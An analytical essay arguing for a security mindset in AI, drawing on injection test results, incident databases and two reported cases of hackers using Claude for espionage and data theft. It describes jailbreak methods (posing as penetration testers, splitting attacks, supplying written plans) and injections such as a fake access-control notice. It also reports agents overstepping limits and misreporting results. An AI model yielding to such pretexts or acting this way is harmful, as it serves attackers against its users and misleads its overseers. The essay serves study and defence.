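# Human attackers in the record of AI failures, and what they show about the need for a security mindset

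## The argument from human attackers and the ideas it uses

In AI safety, the argument from human attackers is that developers should design AI systems with an intelligent opponent in mind, as security engineers do, because people already attack these systems. Most of them run on large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text how to continue or answer the text they receive. Some are chatbots, and others are agents, which act through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. As safeguards, developers train these systems to refuse certain requests, such as requests for weapons instructions, and add filters and monitoring.

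Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns misalignment, meaning that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument from human attackers does not depend on that worry. It runs as follows:

1. Deployed AI systems fail when intelligent people attack them.
2. Testing a system on ordinary inputs puts no limit on what an attacker can make it do.
3. So developers have reason to adopt the practices of security engineering, even if no AI system is ever misaligned.

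Tests of recent models give the first premise good support. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two related models as coding agents acting in the physical world. Indirect injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, worked in 82% to 91% of tests, depending on the model and on how much reasoning the testers allowed. No agent declined a task or asked for confirmation in any recorded episode, even when the instruction was openly harmful. The overall success rate of attacks on Astra rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 94% at high, and the paper's explanation is that a more capable agent is more likely to carry a harmful task through to the end. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the percentages are consistent with only about three dozen episodes per setting, but the premise would hold even if the true rates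 were much lower.

The argument also depends on a premise missing from the list, that the attacks do enough harm to justify the money and effort needed to stop them. How much harm attackers do is an empirical question that reasoning about opponents can't settle.

### A modest conclusion and an ambitious one

"Adopt the practices of security engineering" can mean two things. The modest conclusion is that companies should protect the AI systems they deploy by hiring people to attack a system before release (red-teaming), giving an agent only the access its task requires (least privilege), and planning for safeguards to fail. The ambitious conclusion is that developers should apply the same suspicion when they design and train advanced AI, and should distrust any claim that a trained system is safe until serious attempts to refute it have failed.

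The premises support the modest conclusion fairly directly, but they are not enough to support the ambitious one. A bank can defend its chatbot against thieves without holding any view about how to train an AI system to have the right aims. The two conclusions use different threat models, which are statements of who might attack, what they want, what access they have and how often they can try. The opponent is a person in the modest conclusion and potentially the AI system itself in the ambitious one. The ambitious conclusion therefore needs a further premise, which researchers dispute, that training such a system poses problems like those an attacker poses.

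### The security mindset

Both conclusions recommend a security mindset, which is the habit of asking how an intelligent opponent could make a system fail and distrusting any safety claim that rests on an untested assumption.

The part about opponents comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), he recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box held a card on which the buyer wrote an address for the company to send them to. His friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone whose address he wrote down. He writes that engineers think about how to make things work, while the security mindset means "thinking about how things can be made to fail."

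Some readers objected in the comments under the essay that good engineers think about failure all the time. One commenter, Pat Cahalan, replied, probably rightly, that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as floods or lightning, whereas security professionals study failures that somebody causes on purpose. He added that natural failures are often orders of magnitude more common than malicious ones, so in practice it can be wiser to listen to the engineer. This matters for AI too, because the argument from attackers is less pressing if attackers cause only a small share of the harm.

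The part about assumptions comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the dangers of advanced AI. His *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist, divides Schneier's idea into two skills. "Ordinary paranoia" is the ability to imagine and block attacks. The deeper skill is "defending against mistakes in your own assumptions".

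His example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will read the file, so he encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. But an attacker who can read the disk directly will probably get both the file and the key. Hiding seven keys in seven places hardly helps, because whatever trick exposes the first two will likely expose the seventh. It is better for the computer to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password and impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what he typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who steals the file still cannot log in. The designer no longer has to assume that the file stays secret, though he still protects it as a second line of defence.

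The lesson applies fairly directly to AI agents. "The model will refuse" is the same kind of assumption as "nobody will read the file". An email assistant that cannot send messages to strangers cannot leak a mailbox to one, however cleverly someone tricks it. Yudkowsky also thinks that few people can acquire the deeper skill, but he offers little support for this beyond his experience and examples, and the argument doesn't depend on it.

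A sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), connects the distinction to novelty. For a very simple internet-connected system, a clever ordinary paranoid might get by with standard protections and off-the-shelf software. Someone building a system so new that he must invent his own best practices is in far more trouble. The ambitious conclusion therefore seems to require deep skill, but even the modest one may require more than known practice, because deployed language models are themselves new. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), Schneier and Barath Raghavan write that vendors can block particular tricks once they discover them, but that no general safeguard exists for today's models. They do not know whether anyone can build one while trusted commands and untrusted text reach the model through the same channel.

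Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article on a website that hosted explanations of AI alignment, extends the idea to AI systems as potential opponents. Its central example is AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for an agent that does whatever will maximise a numerical reward signal. Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would control the signal and use it to train the agent to behave as they wished. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal from them. AIXI would still be working as designed, since the design specifies only that it maximise the signal. Much as Schneier did with the ant farm, Hay looked beyond the intended use and considered what the arrangement allowed.

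The article acknowledges an important difference, which is that security engineers cannot redesign thieves, whereas AI developers design the AI, and "if everything goes right the AI should not be an adversary". The first line of defence is therefore to build a system that does not seek to do harm, and containing it comes second. In comments appended to the article, one critic accepts the advice to assume that a powerful optimiser will optimise very well, calling it "intuitive and pretty defensible". He finds it "considerably more speculative" to assume that any impressive use of current training methods may produce a malicious superintelligence. These two assumptions correspond fairly closely to the modest and ambitious conclusions, and someone can accept the first while doubting the second. He adds that recommending the security mindset usually involves a hidden claim that attacks would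 cost more than the extra work of preventing them.

### Hazards, adversaries and repeated attempts

A hazard here means a source of harm that does not choose when or where it occurs, such as a software bug or a misread instruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, uses the word more broadly, for any event or activity that could cause harm. An adversary does choose, and some arithmetic shows how much difference this makes.

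Suppose each attempt to break a safeguard succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a safeguard holds 99 times in 100 (*p* = 0.01), the chance of at least one success is 63% over 100 attempts and 99% over 500. This matters most where one success is enough, as when a thief needs to copy a database only once.

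The same calculation applies to a bug. A fault that appears in 1% of uses will almost certainly appear at least once in 500 uses. Adversaries differ because their attempts are not independent of each other.

A human attacker learns from failure. Suppose his chance of success is 1% on the first try and rises by one percentage point with each failure. His chance of having succeeded is 43% after ten tries and 90% after twenty. If he learned nothing, it would be 10% and 18%. The rate of learning here is invented, but with almost any learning, a calculation that treats each try as independent underestimates the attacker's chance of success.

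An attacker can also reuse what works. Over 1,000 uses, an accident with a 1% chance of happening on each use will happen about ten times. An attacker who needs a hundred tries to find an input that reliably works can succeed on the other 900, unless someone fixes the flaw first, and he can pass the input to other people. A universal jailbreak is an input that works on nearly all forbidden requests without adaptation, so the search need happen only once.

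According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), prompt injection attackers who get ten tries succeed about half the time, based on developers' own reports for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. If the tries were independent, each would succeed roughly 7% of the time, and an attacker with fifty tries would succeed at least once roughly 97% of the time. The update uses "prompt injection" loosely, to mean inputs designed to circumvent safeguards. The reported success rate had been falling slightly over time.

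Assuming that attempts are independent can also overstate an attacker's chances. A 1% success rate might mean that one trick in a hundred always works and the rest never do, in which case repeating a failed trick 500 times won't help. The defender can also limit the number of attempts. To keep an attacker's total chance of success below 1% over 500 independent attempts, the safeguard can fail only about once in 50,000 tries. If the attacker loses his account after ten attempts, a failure rate of one in 1,000 is enough, provided he can't open another account.

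The same contrast explains why ordinary testing gives so little protection. A developer who samples 300 ordinary conversations and finds no failure can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such conversations fail, but he has learned almost nothing about inputs that someone picks because they cause failure. In an extreme example from the MIRI dialogue, a system that accepts one kilobyte of input has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs per second would take something like 10²²⁹¹ seconds to find one, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. An opponent who understands the system might find one in an afternoon. Yudkowsky argues that the search for rare bad inputs is what matters, rather than any hostility behind it, and so he extends the argument from human attackers to AI systems that search very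 hard for ways to meet a goal.

Arbital makes the point with logical quantifiers. A bridge builder needs a design that stands up, while the builder of a secure system needs a design that defeats every attack an opponent can think of. The added "every" makes success harder to achieve. It also makes success harder to recognise, because a hundred failed attacks do not show that the next will fail.

Language models are poorly suited to security because their training is, in Schneier and Raghavan's words, "oriented toward the average case", while security depends on the extreme case. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that tests against a fixed list of known attacks badly understate what people achieve when they adapt their attacks to the defence they face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even a skilled red team's failure to find problems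 does not show that the risk is low, particularly if the team had little time or access.

### The AI as tool, barrier and trusted helper

An AI system can play three different roles in an attack, and they call for different defences.

A human attacker can use an AI system that is working as its developers intended. For example, a fraudster might ask a chatbot for a polite letter about an overdue invoice, then send it to a thousand people who owe nothing. This is misuse, a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "malicious use".

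The model can be a barrier when an attacker wants something that its safeguards are meant to block. The attacker then looks for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to provide it anyway. Nasr and colleagues recorded one successful attempt that presented a request for dangerous technical information as a document in a spy thriller. Jailbreaking is usually a step towards misuse, because once it succeeds the attacker can use the model like any other tool.

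An attacker can also turn a trusted model against the person it serves. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in text that the model will process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator. Nasr and colleagues give an example in which the attacker disguised instructions to a workplace assistant as an access-control notice. According to the notice, the assistant had to invite an outsider to the company's messaging system before it could finish its user's task. The user had done nothing wrong and was the intended victim.

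Nasr and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose intent the attacker defeats. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user. Schneier and Raghavan call both "prompt injection", but the distinction is useful because the victims differ and so do some of the remedies. Cutting an assistant's access to a mailbox limits what an injected instruction can do, but it doesn't stop a user from asking for a poison recipe.

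Adversarial robustness, meaning how well a system keeps behaving as intended on inputs chosen to make it fail, bears directly only on jailbreaks and prompt injection. A perfectly robust chatbot would still write the fraudster's letter, because writing polite letters is intended behaviour. To stop him, a company has to vet its users, watch for patterns across accounts and close criminals' accounts. It could also train the model to refuse such letters, though this would make the model somewhat less useful to people with real invoices to chase. The fraudster would then look for a jailbreak, and robustness would matter. A count of crimes committed with AI therefore doesn't show how many of them a more robust model would have prevented.

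## How much of the recorded harm involves an attacker

About half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reports of harm from AI, involve someone who caused the harm on purpose. Most of these people used AI to run scams or to make fake videos and images. Very few had to break a safeguard or take over somebody else's assistant. These proportions are rough and reflect only what people report, but they are a reasonable starting point for judging how much harm we can cite in the argument from human attackers.

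### How the AIID and MIT's tracker work

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. It is modelled on the databases of accidents and faults in aviation and computer security, which help people learn from past failures. Anyone can submit a report, often a news story, and the editors group reports about the same event under one numbered incident. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an incident is an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. Most of the incident titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". By March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, about four per incident.

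MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read the reports on each of these incidents and label it under several schemes. The causal scheme covers whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the cause was intentional, and whether the harm came before or after the system's release. The domain scheme has seven broad areas of risk, such as "malicious actors" and "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", divided into 24 narrower ones.

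The model labelled about half of all incidents as intentional. "Malicious actors" is the largest domain, and the vast majority of its incidents are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. "Intentional" is probably a little broader than "involving an attacker", because it would also cover a company that deliberately uses software to fix prices.

MIT's year-by-year charts show the intentional share rising every year from 2021 to 2025, along with the share of fraud and scams. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents. The share that the tracker attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell over the same years, but such failures didn't necessarily become rarer. Suppose 30 of a year's 100 incidents are robustness failures. If the next year is the same except for 100 additional scams, the share of robustness failures falls from 30% to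 15%, although their number hasn't changed.

All of this depends on labels assigned by a language model. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of their reliability. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on 10 incidents and labelled them independently, then settled their disagreements. The team compared the agreed labels with those from eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using. It judged each model against how well the two reviewers had agreed with each other before their discussion.

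All eight models comfortably beat that yardstick on the causal labels, which include intent. They did worst on risk levels under the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less often than chance. The team rewrote the instructions for that scheme, and Claude Opus 4.6 then matched or beat the human yardstick on every scheme. But the team scored the new instructions on the same 10 incidents it had used to improve them, so the result may overstate how well the model does. Ten incidents also provide only 10 judgements of intent. The pilot is some evidence that a model can tell a scam from a malfunction, which is usually easy, but little evidence that it can make finer distinctions reliably.

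### The 2026 entries, sorted by the role of the AI

Every three months, Daniel Atherton, who researches incidents for the AIID, groups the database's new entries by type of harm. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers 109 entries added from February to April, and the next roundup covers 148 added from May to July.

| Type of harm | February to April | May to July |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
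| Political influence and misinformation | 16 | 25 |
| Synthetic sexual abuse | 11 | 12 |
| Agent failures and cyber misuse | 12 (7 and 5) | 11 |
| Everything else | 48 | 73 |
| Total | 109 | 148 |

In the row on agents and cyber misuse, the like-for-like figures are 12 for the spring and 11 for the summer. In the spring Atherton listed five cyber cases separately from seven in which agents failed at ordinary work, and in the summer he put both kinds into one group of 11. Comparing the five with the 11 would wrongly suggest that cyber misuse had doubled.

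Scams, political influence and sexual abuse make up 113 of the 257 entries, or 44%. In nearly all of them, the AI is a tool that works as its makers intended. Fraudsters in Albania used the likeness of an emergency physician to sell a "miracle" cream. Other fraudsters made a picture of a couple's missing puppy and asked the couple to pay the vet. In Bulgaria, a network of Facebook accounts with AI-generated profile pictures reportedly amplified a political party's posts before an election. Making the AI more robust would not have helped in these cases, just as it would not have helped with the fraudster's invoice letter.

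The groups do not cleanly separate incidents that involve an attacker from those that do not. The political group includes an incident in which the chatbot Grok reportedly labelled an authentic video of the Israeli prime minister a deepfake, a mistake that involved no attacker. Other groups include people who meant harm. Several chatbot entries concern people who reportedly consulted ChatGPT before a stabbing or a shooting, and one entry on unreliable documents concerns a man whose fabricated screenshot reportedly put his former girlfriend in jail. These errors shift the total in opposite directions, so 44% is probably not far off.

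Cases in which the AI is a barrier to the attacker are much rarer. The clearest is the theft of Mexican government data with the help of a jailbroken Claude. Sometimes an attacker hardly needed a jailbreak. For example, users of X asked Grok to sexualise pictures of a woman who had recently been killed, and Grok reportedly did so. The more obvious fault here is a weak or missing safeguard, which a company could discover by trying the request once.

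In a few other cases, attackers turned a trusted system against the people it served. Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, reportedly stole users' credentials. Someone hid instructions to an AI system in a petition to a Brazilian labour court. A message in Morse code reportedly led a trading bot linked to Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens, and attackers reportedly took over well-known Instagram accounts through Meta's support bot.

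Including the Mexican theft, at least five of the 257 entries, or about 2%, involve someone breaking a safeguard or subverting an assistant. If the two roundups contain five more such cases, the share is still under 5%. One other attack fits none of these roles because its target was the model itself. Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's capabilities on a large scale.

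Planted instructions work most of the time in tests of the kind that *When Coding Agents Get Arms* describes, yet the AIID contains only a handful of such attacks. There are at least three possible explanations. Criminals may have easier ways to make money, such as fake advertisements, which take less skill than injecting instructions. Agents with access to anything worth stealing may still be too few to attract many thieves. Or the attacks may go unnoticed and so unreported, as when an assistant secretly forwards its owner's mailbox. Either of the first two explanations would mean the danger is smaller for now, but under the second it would grow as companies give agents more access. We can't tell from the AIID which explanation is right.

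Most of the deliberate harm in these lists calls for measures outside the model, such as vetting advertisers and helping people check who is calling them. Anyone who cites AI crime to defend the security mindset should therefore choose the examples carefully.

### Six ways in which AI causes harm

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), by Mia Hoffmann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the ways AI leads to harm more finely, into three intentional and three unintentional mechanisms. The examples in the table come from Atherton's roundups.

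| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design (intentional) | Someone builds a system in order to do harm | A ransomware operation run by a language model reportedly targeted a production database |
| Misuse (intentional) | Someone uses a system for harm that its developers did not intend | Google alleged that a group had used Gemini to create phishing sites |
| Attack on an AI system (intentional) | Someone manipulates a system into harmful behaviour | The Morse code message to the trading bot |
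| AI failure (unintentional) | The system makes an error or malfunctions | A delivery robot crashed into a bus shelter after failing to detect the glass |
| Failure of human oversight (unintentional) | A person who should catch an error misses it | A law firm reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion with AI-generated mistakes |
| Integration harm (unintentional) | The system works, but using it in that setting does damage | An agent completed a programming task that a project had set aside to teach a newcomer |

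Hoffmann argues that no single kind of prevention can deal with all six, and the examples support her. A filter that blocks requests for phishing sites won't help a robot see glass, and better vision wouldn't have helped the newcomer, whose task the agent completed correctly.

Her division also shows that the tracker's "intentional" label covers different kinds of harm. Security engineering applies most directly to attacks on AI systems and hardly at all to harm by design, because someone who builds a system for crime will not install safeguards against himself. Limits on what a system can do might also reduce unintentional harm, such as an agent deleting a database by mistake, though the case for them doesn't depend on there being an attacker.

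### A count of misbehaving AI

The Loss of Control Observatory instead counts cases in which the AI itself seems to have acted against its user's wishes. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Observatory relies on people posting about their experiences on X (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026, *Scheming in the wild*).

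Their software collects posts that mention an AI system along with a word suggesting deception or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. One language model discards the plainly irrelevant posts, and a stronger one scores the rest out of 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and for which mundane explanations are less plausible. The evidence may be partial and the behaviour minor. The software then merges posts about the same event. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, this process reduced about 3.4 million posts to 183,420, then to 895 with a score of at least 5, and then to 698 incidents.

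The 698 cases include both scheming, which the paper defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction. Screenshots can be fake, and users can leave out the part of the conversation that explains what happened. The authors tell the scoring model to be conservative when in doubt. In a test on 52 posts, it agreed with the consensus of two experts slightly better than the experts had agreed with each other. But the experts saw only what was in the posts, so this agreement doesn't show that the posts were accurate.

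Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 by late August, including more than 300 in July, nearly twice June's figure. Software developers had posted most of them. In one, an Australian gym member's OpenClaw agent reportedly removed another person from the waiting list for a popular morning class to give its user the place. It later apologised but could not restore the other person's position. Most of the incidents did no serious damage, according to *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* (2026), a report by the Croatian news outlet Dalmacija Danas.

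The gym case has no human attacker. Pooling the Observatory's 1,600 incidents with the 257 from the AIID's roundups would be a mistake, because the two projects have such different conditions for entry. It would reduce deliberate harm by people from about half of the total to less than a tenth. A scam usually reaches the AIID when a journalist or fact-checker writes about it, whereas a disobedient agent reaches the Observatory when a programmer posts a screenshot. Shaffer Shane and his co-authors are probably right that databases like the AIID under-represent scheming, because a technical mishap in which nobody dies rarely makes the news. But nobody is searching X for every fake advertisement either, and such a search might well find more than 1,600.

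So the record is not enough to determine whether people or AI systems cause more of the trouble. It does indicate that human attackers dominate the incidents that reach the news, and that agents disregard their instructions often enough for users to complain about it daily.

### What the counts cannot show

Part of the problem is that a count of incidents mixes up several quantities. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three of them, and a simple equation expresses the point:

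*N* = *r* × *E* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of recorded incidents, *E* is exposure (how much people use the systems), *h* is the rate of harm per unit of use, and *r* is the proportion of harms that are reported. Someone who wants to know whether AI is becoming more dangerous usually cares about *h*, but the databases contain only *N*.

The Observatory recorded 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the initial screening increased only 1.7-fold, so a general rise in talk about misbehaving AI doesn't explain the difference, but growth in the use of agents might. If people used agents three times as much by the end, and were 60% more likely to post convincing evidence when something went wrong, the count would rise 4.8-fold with no change in how the agents behaved. Those two usage and reporting figures are invented, and nobody has published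 the real ones, but agents were certainly spreading fast. The increase in incidents is a reason to examine agents more closely, but it doesn't measure how much worse they have become.

Comparing two periods can help, because *r* cancels out if it stays the same. An analyst who can also estimate the growth in use can then work out whether harm per use is rising. Mengesha and colleagues recommend this approach, and advise giving no answer where the evidence is too thin. But *r* probably changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing pressures on the AIID: public interest in AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes each new failure less newsworthy and so leads to under-reporting. The paper suggests that under-reporting is much the stronger of the two. Voluntary reports in aviation have the same problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes NASA's warning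 that its collection cannot show how often problems occur or provide a stable trend.

The share of recorded harms that involve an attacker is no more reliable than the totals. If attackers and accidents cause the same number of harms, but a harm from an attacker is three times as likely to be in the news, attackers will account for 75% of the database. The direction of the real bias is hard to determine. Scams have angry victims, and police announce arrests, whereas someone wrongly refused a benefit may never learn that an algorithm was involved. On the other hand, hidden attacks on assistants are easy to miss.

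The editors' choices also affect these shares. After fake political videos appeared around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched back through the local press for earlier cases. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 political entries in his summer roundup concern Kosovo. Without them, the combined share of scams, influence and sexual abuse that summer would drop from 43% to 37%. In the spring, nine of the 22 scam entries came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and some described events from 2023 and 2024. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency.

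His searches partly correct an older imbalance. Incident databases over-represent large English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that matched AI incidents with companies' disclosures to American regulators. But the correction also makes trends hard to read. The AIID gained 108 entries in the three months to January 2026, Atherton reported, then 109, then 148. By 15 November its numbering had reached 1828, some 210 above the last entry in the summer roundup. The faster pace could come from more harm, more reporting or more hours of editing.

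Even a complete list of incidents would not show how much harm each one did. A ring in Taiwan that used voice-changing software allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million, or about US$28 million. That case is one entry in the AIID, as is the puppy incident. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), a single entry in another incident monitor, covers the Observatory's 300 or so incidents from July.

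Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked how often chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users who sought support. A language model found two matching entries in the AIID for 2024, covering one case each. For 2025 it found 12, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Nearly all of the increase in cases came from a few composite entries, including one on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

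Severity ratings might seem to solve the problem, but people disagree about them. In MIT's pilot, the two reviewers rated each of the 10 incidents for 10 types of harm. The team measured their agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ *w* *O*) / (Σ *w* *E*)

In this formula, *O* is how often each pair of ratings occurred, *E* is how often it would occur by chance, and *w* is the square of the gap between the ratings. Confusing a 1 with a 4 therefore counts nine times as much as confusing a 2 with a 3. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers scored 0.31, so their weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would have produced. Several models' ratings agreed with the final labels better than that, but 0.31 is easy to beat. Two informed people who read the same reports differed this much about how bad the incidents were, so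 we cannot use a model's severity ratings to say with any confidence whether attackers cause a tenth of the harm, half of it, or most of it.

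## Hackers who used Claude for espionage and data theft

In two of the best-known cases of AI misuse, hackers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to break into company and government networks. They got past its refusals by claiming to be security professionals doing legitimate tests of those networks. Anthropic eventually closed their accounts, but the hackers had already broken into some of their targets.

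### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first operation, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of them, and has "high confidence" that it worked for the Chinese state.

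The hackers had built a program that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. One copy might list the computers on a network while another checked whether a stolen password worked. Most of the tools were open-source programs that security testers also use. A person chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from inspecting a network to breaking into it. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimates that each attack needed perhaps four to six such decisions.

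Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks. To get around this, the hackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. The story was plausible because companies pay people to break into their networks. The hackers also split up the attack, so each copy of Claude saw only a job that looked innocent by itself.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but it's not obvious what this is a percentage of. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Measured by time, the human share of that step was about 3% or 4%. But this leaves out building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat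 intelligence team, described that as the hardest part. Klein thinks the operation would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude. The 80% to 90% is best read as a rough measure of the labour the hackers saved once their framework was running.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret. The hackers had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But this obstacle is accidental and will presumably shrink as models become more reliable.

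The volume of activity eventually exposed the group. At its peak, the framework sent thousands of requests, often several per second, faster than any human could type. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved the automatic filters that flag malicious requests and began developing ways to detect such attacks earlier.

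### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outsiders could check very little of this. After a break-in, investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, so that others can look for them in their own systems. Anthropic published none. As the computer scientist Toby Murray pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025), other organisations could not tell whether they had also been victims. Klein replied to similar criticism by saying Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. That may help those firms and labs, but it doesn't let anyone else test the company's claims.

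Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, added that the techniques were all familiar and that defenders already know how to detect them. This is a fair objection to the claim that the hackers invented something new. It matters less for the argument from human attackers, which depends only on people having got a model to do what its developer had trained it to refuse.

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asking why models should give hackers what they want "90% of the time" when other users struggle to get good results. Anthropic's figure is the share of the work that Claude did, some of it badly, but Tentler seems to have treated it as a success rate. The hackers failed against most of their targets, and Murray suggests that Claude's unreliability may be the reason.

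An unreliable tool can still be useful to someone with many targets. If a hacker has a 10% chance of breaking into each of 30 organisations, and the attempts are independent, he has a 96% chance of breaking into at least one. He also loses little when an attempt fails, as long as nobody catches him.

The attribution to China is harder to assess. Klein said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American company's model, where they were likely to be noticed, and wondered whether they wanted publicity. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China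 does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. The argument from human attackers doesn't depend on who employed the hackers.

Some critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an American senator he was being manipulated by people seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic has an interest in making its model sound powerful, which is a reason for caution about its claims of the model's autonomy, but it has much less reason to invent a failure of its own safeguards.

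Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made the most useful criticism. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but wrote that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had really sped up or how often people had to step in. We can be fairly confident that the hackers got past Claude's refusals by deceiving it, but without those details we can be much less confident about how much they gained from using it.

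### The theft of Mexican government data

The second case, *Incident 1430* in the AI Incident Database, depends less on Anthropic's account. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, reported in late February 2026 that someone had used Claude to break into Mexican government networks. Its researchers were searching for signs of recent attacks when they found extensive conversations with Claude that the attacker had left publicly accessible. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) contrasts these recovered conversations with the evidence about GTG-1002, which came only from Anthropic's monitoring.

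The attacks began in December 2025. Gambit first said they lasted about a month, but later accounts extend them to mid-February. In February, Gambit counted ten government bodies and a financial institution as victims, according to Paganini's *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (2026), while later accounts mention nine government agencies. Check Point Research attributes the attacks to a single person, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group.

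According to Gambit, the hackers took 150 gigabytes of data from victims that included Mexico's federal tax authority, its national electoral institute and several state governments. The data included voter records, civil registry files, government employees' login details and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million can't be a count of living citizens. The security company SOCRadar says the data also reportedly included sensitive details about victims of domestic violence. Gambit believes the hackers wanted government employees' identities, although it isn't clear what they did with them.

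The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026) reports that the hackers told Claude they were taking part in a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation pays people who find flaws in its systems. Claude objected when they also asked it to delete logs and hide its command history: "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions." The hackers then stopped arguing and gave it a detailed written plan to follow, which worked. Getting past the safeguards took them about 40 minutes.

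Even then, Claude kept refusing some requests and asking for evidence of permission. The hackers sent Claude more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands, or about five per prompt. They therefore seem to have directed Claude much more closely than the espionage group did. Claude still generated and ran about three quarters of the commands on the victims' systems, according to Gambit.

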